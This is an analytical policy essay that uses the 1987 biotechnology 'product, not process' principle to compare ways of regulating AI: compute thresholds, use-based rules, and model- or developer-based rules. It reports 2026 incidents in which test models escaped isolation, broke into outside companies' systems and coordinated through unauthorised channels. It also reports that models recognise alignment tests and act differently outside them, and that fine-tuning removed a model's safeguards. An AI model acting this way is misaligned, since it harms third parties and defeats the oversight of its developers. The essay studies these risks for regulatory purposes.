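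ESM3, a family of protein-design models, is an example from biology. It was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they call this subjective and cite researchers who doubt that current tools add much risk. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if they count as general-purpose, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines tie that status to generating language. ESM3 generates proteins, so the Commission probably can't designate it.

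A fixed line also goes out of date. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year, though the estimate depends on subjective weights. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared technical progress between early 2023 and late 2024, but they measured average efficiency, while MIRI tracked the model that reached each level with the least compute. On either estimate, models like B become more common. Developers also keep spending more on training, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would soon cross a line dating from 2023.

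Lowering the threshold would catch B, but *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that a threshold low enough to stop harmful uses of small models would also disrupt much ordinary business and academic work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, partly because it doesn't measure how widely people use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a first screen and notes that none of the threshold regimes it surveyed attaches duties to the computation a model uses after training.

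The reply is reasonably convincing for A, which at worst undergoes an evaluation it didn't need, but it doesn't address B, which may not be evaluated at all.

### Experience and new hazards

The 1987 committee was calm about engineered organisms partly because of its assumptions about biology, and several incidents in 2026 bear on whether those assumptions hold for AI. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during similar tests.

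The committee could cite more than a decade of rDNA work without a hazard unique to the technique. For AI, the best comparable evidence may be the search Anthropic ran after its incidents. It covered about 481 million records, mostly from testing and training, and found no other case as severe. Such behaviour seems rare, at least where the search could detect it.

But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety when people can miss incidents. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January and came to light only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving one another messages, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how important that was. Developers also keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so years of safe use of an old model are weak evidence that its successor is safe.

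The claim that the risks are the same in kind is easier to defend. Stolen passwords and malicious software are old problems, and for decades computer worms have spread without anyone steering them. Anthropic concluded that its incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend, but it was comparing them with the behaviour of its own earlier models. The equivalent of the 1987 comparison would be with ordinary software, such as a worm, which carries out a plan that a person wrote. OpenAI describes its agents as taking dangerous actions "that no human directed", so the way this familiar damage came about is at least partly new.

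One of Anthropic's comparisons also supports treating the model as the product. Anthropic found the same fault, reasoning biased towards justifying the next action, in the hacking tests and in an earlier business exercise where a Claude model had rationalized fixing prices. A reviewer for either application alone would have seen only one of the two cases.

### Predicting a model from its parent

Kelman's committee expected an engineered organism to behave like its parent plus the added trait. The nearest equivalent in AI is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Wang and colleagues describe this as modifying a working model, which keeps its broad abilities and may get better at certain tasks. That description makes the committee's expectation look plausible for fine-tuned models.

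The main evidence against it is emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) defines this as broad misbehaviour, far outside the subject of the fine-tuning, in a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour such as writing insecure code. It is as if a breeder had added frost tolerance to a potato and found that the plant now poisoned the soil. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have produced the effect in models of many families and sizes, sometimes with training data that was harmless or seemed unrelated to the behaviour.

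Screening the data doesn't fully solve this. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, filtered out numbers with bad associations such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model became misaligned too. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, so the problem doesn't affect every use of machine-written data. Still, training data that looks clean doesn't guarantee that the finished model is safe.

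OpenAI's incident may be an accidental case. The company trains some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it believes this training led agents with separate tasks to cooperate through unauthorised channels. If so, the training produced the intended trait, but the trait also appeared where OpenAI didn't want it.

There is reason to think prediction will improve. *Follow the Gradient* reviews research that found patterns inside models that predict emergent misalignment and can be used to control it. Different kinds of bad fine-tuning seem to produce a similar internal pattern, so a reviewer might one day look for it directly. Another project, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), aims to predict misalignment from the training data. So far, though, Anthropic has been unable to find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. In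 a simulated version of that test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its close successor, Mythos 5.1.

If a model's training data and parent model are poor guides to its behaviour, regulators have more reason to follow the 1987 principle and test the finished model. But the committee also relied on predictability to argue that most organisms needed little scrutiny, and AI developers can't yet claim the same for their models.

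Testing the finished model is also harder than testing a plant. Corn grows the same way whether or not the field is a trial plot, but a model that can recognise a test of its conduct may behave differently outside it. A good test result is therefore less informative than a good field trial. Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability in *Notes* (November 2026), the research log of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because a test environment looked fake.

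### Environment and release

The committee could usually say where an organism would be released, and many proposed releases would return it to familiar farmland. Many AI deployments also have a predictable setting. The shop assistant has a known interface and can reach only a short list of records. Even the 2026 incidents give some support to the idea that a well-managed setting limits harm. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had really been cut off from the internet.

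But specialists had built those environments to test dangerous abilities, and they were wrong about what the environments contained. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the Mythos 5 case, researchers later replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the outside systems were real. The model stopped taking harmful actions only when the evidence was unambiguous. Reviewers would therefore need to know how a model interprets its setting as well as what the setting is. They can't even list the settings when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, as with the smallest version of ESM3.

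The last premise, that harm comes only after release, was mostly implicit in 1987, because the committee was writing about organisms that someone had decided to put outdoors. The best argument for it is that the AI companies were running their models with weaker safeguards than customers would normally get. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. One could also say that a model is in effect released as soon as it can reach outside systems.

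That defence abandons the idea that regulators can wait until a product goes on sale. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both saw models break into real organisations during standard testing before deployment. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Rules that apply only once a company sells or deploys an application would not have covered it. Biotechnology oversight starts earlier, with laboratory experiments and field trials.

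## Whether to regulate AI by use, model or developer

### Who cites biotechnology, and for what

The comparison between AI and genetic engineering is older than the 1987 paper. The Niskanen Center quotes a 1984 AI Magazine article by Edward Dickson, who thought the young AI industry could learn from how companies had commercialised genetic engineering. But it is hard to find an AI proposal that names the 1987 paper, the slogan "product, not process" or the Coordinated Framework as its model. Most people who argue for regulating AI by use don't mention biotechnology. Haris Yusoff notes in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* that the terms "product trigger" and "process trigger" usually appear in writing about gene technology, not AI.

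When writers on AI bring up biotechnology, they often mean the 1975 Asilomar conference. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The genetic engineering part is about moratoria. Laboratories everywhere paused rDNA experiments until participants at Asilomar agreed on how to resume them. Vermeer contrasts this with 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. He had broken his government's rules, and other researchers had known about his work and not stopped him. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also draws on the conference.

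The scientists at Asilomar restricted a technique in 1975 because nobody yet knew what its products would be like, whereas Kelman's committee wrote the 1987 paper after more than a decade of laboratory experience. People can therefore cite biotechnology in favour of rules on either the process or the product of AI, depending on whether they think AI is at the stage biotechnology had reached in 1975 or 1987, respectively.

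The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* comes closer to the use-based argument. Christopher Caine and David Beier, a former biotechnology executive, credit American success in the field partly to politicians' restraint, and they prefer rules for particular subjects to one set of rules for all AI. But they draw on the general history of biotechnology rather than any principle about products.

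Wang and colleagues come closest to using the precedent explicitly when they cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops as a warning. They argue that the law pushed seed companies from rDNA to mutation breeding, whose crops may be just as risky or riskier. They call such ways around a rule "perverse innovations", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Dan Burk, and conclude that AI rules should generally target applications and their consequences.

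This history is slightly oversimplified. Mutation breeding is older than the EU's law, so the law can at most have made it more attractive. The example still shows a weakness of process triggers, including compute thresholds, but it doesn't show that regulators should focus on uses instead. Canada's novel-trait rule closes the same loophole, and its equivalent for AI would be a rule about models, requiring review of any model with a worrying new ability.

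### The opposite lesson from Australia

Powles and Yusoff, in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, offer Australia's gene technology regulator as a model for AI. The law behind it took effect in June 2001 and has an explicitly process-based trigger. It defines gene technology as any technique for modifying genes or other genetic material, and it prohibits making, breeding, supplying or possessing a modified organism unless the activity is licensed, exempt, officially classed as low-risk or part of an emergency response. The rules apply from the laboratory stage, years before there is a product to sell. The regulator assesses risks to people and the environment and does not weigh them against economic benefits.

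Yusoff contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which borrows from product safety law and mostly applies when a company is about to put a system on the market. The Act also leaves companies to assess much of the risk themselves, based on the system's intended use. In one of Yusoff's examples, an app that estimates fertility from body temperature can change risk category depending on whether it is meant for conception or contraception. That seems defensible, since a wrong reading has worse consequences for someone trying to avoid pregnancy. Yusoff's example of a hospital note-taking tool is more troubling. A company can sell the tool for routine office work, but its actual use is medical, because it can put invented facts into a patient's record that a doctor relies on to choose a treatment.

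One objection to copying Australia is that AI is already too widespread for a regulator to oversee every use. Powles and Yusoff reply that the methods of molecular biology are widespread too, and that the regulator copes by classing routine work as exempt or low-risk. This addresses concerns about paperwork better than concerns about enforcement, because the Australian system relies on biosafety committees at more than 200 accredited institutions, whereas anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model on a rented computer without belonging to an institution. They also write that holding back a technology until it has a record of safe use saves innovation, but they don't compare Australia with countries that regulate less.

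Under the Australian law, the technique determines who has to apply, but the regulator then assesses what the applicant plans to do with a particular organism. This makes the law easier to reconcile with the 1987 paper than its trigger alone suggests. A National Research Council committee defended much the same arrangement for American crops in 2002.

### The case for regulating uses

*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for technology-neutral law in its purest form. It reasons that killing is illegal whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or an AI system, so the law should punish bad outcomes regardless of the means. The article also mocks Colorado's legal definition of AI as so broad that it is hard to exclude a light switch. On this view there should be no AI regulation, not even special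 laws for AI in hiring or lending. Technology neutrality therefore differs from use-based AI regulation, although people often defend them together.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also argues that regulators who wait can learn from experience, while early rules may impose burdens that are hard to undo. In the meantime, agencies can apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. As a precedent, ICLE cites a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, under which the Federal Aviation Administration could not write rules to protect passengers until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred.

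The details of that precedent support the other side. Launches still needed a license from the FAA, which could enforce safety standards for the general public throughout. The law limited only regulation to protect passengers, who had received written warnings and consented to the risk. The companies whose computers AI agents broke into in 2026 were more like people living under the flight path than passengers. An AI law that closely followed the spaceflight law would let adults try experimental products at their own risk, but it would also require licenses for activities that endanger outsiders.

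Wang and colleagues are less absolute than AEI. They would allow rules based on a model's technical features if three conditions hold:

- Technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They think AI that helps people make biological weapons might qualify, since punishing someone after a pandemic is too late. They also point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as information, so governments can screen DNA orders and license laboratories without regulating the model. Such controls make sense for biology, where the last steps are physical, but they help less with hacking, where an AI agent may be able to carry out the whole attack over a network.

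These arguments arose in the debate over California's SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, in its later versions, at a cost of at least $100 million. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting.

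Those objections do not justify regulating by use alone. The complaint about size is about a rule triggered by how a model is made, and a regulator could address it by testing small models too. The complaint about setting resembles the 1987 committee's insistence on considering the receiving environment. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but required less of developers.

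Rules on use are also easier to enforce than rules on development, according to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026). A government can see how local banks and hospitals use AI, but it can't easily see what a foreign laboratory is training, because a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. People can also copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin concludes that rules on domestic use are feasible, and that rules on development can make local companies more open and accountable but can't limit what the rest of the world builds. This is a good reason not to expect too much from one country's model rules, but a weaker reason not to have them, since a country whose own companies are at the frontier can still reduce the accidents those companies cause.

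### The case for regulating models and developers

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, beginning with research and development. Training gives models abilities that their designers did not program and sometimes did not expect, so regulating a list of applications will miss some of the dangers. They also describe an experiment in which MIT researchers spent about $200 on fine-tuning to remove Meta's safeguards from a model the company had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then answered questions about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. A law against releasing viruses applies to the person who asks such a question, and only after the safeguards have been removed.

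Leicht reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that regulators judge harms one at a time under product rules. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, and a regulator who looks only at crime can't weigh it against the benefits of tutoring. Some harms also build up across many products. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone or app would have caught it. Leicht would therefore regulate inputs, such as computing power and the companies that build models, and accept that some scams and job losses will happen. But a government that limits computing power still has to decide how much tutoring to give up for a given reduction in crime.

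*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out the most detailed alternative. It proposes regulating the large companies at the frontier, perhaps five to ten in the United States, and gives $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development as an example of a trigger. It argues that use-based rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. A 2025 Texas bill, for example, might have required an employer who advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. And a business that licenses a model can do little about a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training.

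Ball and Ramakrishnan also explain why regulators can't simply copy the 1987 principle and let a model's dangerous properties trigger the rules. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. And if developers fall under the rules only when they find a dangerous property, they have a reason not to look for one. Plant breeders face this temptation less often because they usually know which trait they have added, while AI developers have to search for a model's abilities after training it.

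Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking instead of biotechnology. Drug regulators approve individual products, which works because a pill that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous when its maker gets careless. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. In their view, AI is more like banking because developers keep changing their systems and have to keep defending them against new attacks. Some risks, such as a spy stealing an important training method, don't come from a released model at all.

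This is a persuasive reason to supervise companies as well as models, but a small company with an efficient or specialised model could escape the spending trigger, just as it could escape a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to update a spending trigger less often than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened AI to products such as cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed FAA-style technical testing of frontier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month would require frontier developers to test for these risks, bring in outside evaluators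 and disclose incidents. The developer would therefore be responsible, though much of what the government examined would be the model.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further, proposing to let the government block risky training and to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period is a rule about process, because it would apply whatever the next model turns out to be like. The worry behind it is that AI could speed up its own development faster than anyone can test the results. The 1987 committee had no reason to consider this, since engineered corn does not help design the next variety. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". A company that already has a large compliance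 staff might well benefit from rules that burden its rivals, although that doesn't make the rules wrong.

A required test also depends on having enough staff to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore delay almost no releases. In biotechnology, by contrast, agencies with too few reviewers have delayed products, because companies usually have to wait for a decision.

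### What current laws attach to

By December 2026, governments had mixed these approaches. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares state and international rules for frontier AI. It finds that the rules impose largely similar duties, such as assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and publishing safety plans, but differ more in what those duties apply to.

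| Law | What brings something under it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's generality, with extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; for systemic risk, also testing and incident reports | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use, such as hiring or medical devices | Risk management, data quality, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
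| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same compute line and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
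| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The EU regulates both models and uses, but it has delayed the rules that depend on use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates. Meanwhile, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers since August 2026. Ordinary law still applies to uses during the delay, and some places already have specific rules. ICLE describes California regulations that hold employers responsible for discriminatory hiring software even when an outside vendor supplied it, and a New York City law that requires bias audits of such tools.

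The three state laws are hybrids. The compute threshold is a process trigger, the revenue threshold identifies the developer, and most of the duties concern how the company manages risk. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026, describe the New York and Illinois versions. Combining the two thresholds spares small companies and universities, but it leaves gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover a start-up that spent $2 billion in a year on one enormous model and earned only $50 million. California would require a public report when the start-up released the model, but not the full safety framework. A very rich company could also build a highly capable model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations and avoid the frontier-model duties for that model.

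SB 53 fills one gap in rules on use by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally and to send summaries to the state's emergency services office.

The federal position is less clear. Koonin reports that a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing and stated that the order should not be read as a licensing requirement. Two months later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, the United States had a form of model-based regulation in practice, but without published rules that a developer could follow or a court could check.

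The EU may soon have to decide how early in a model's development its own rules apply. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that escaped from test environments, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December 2026. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. The exemption applies to research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a test still counts as laboratory work after the model breaks into another company's computers.
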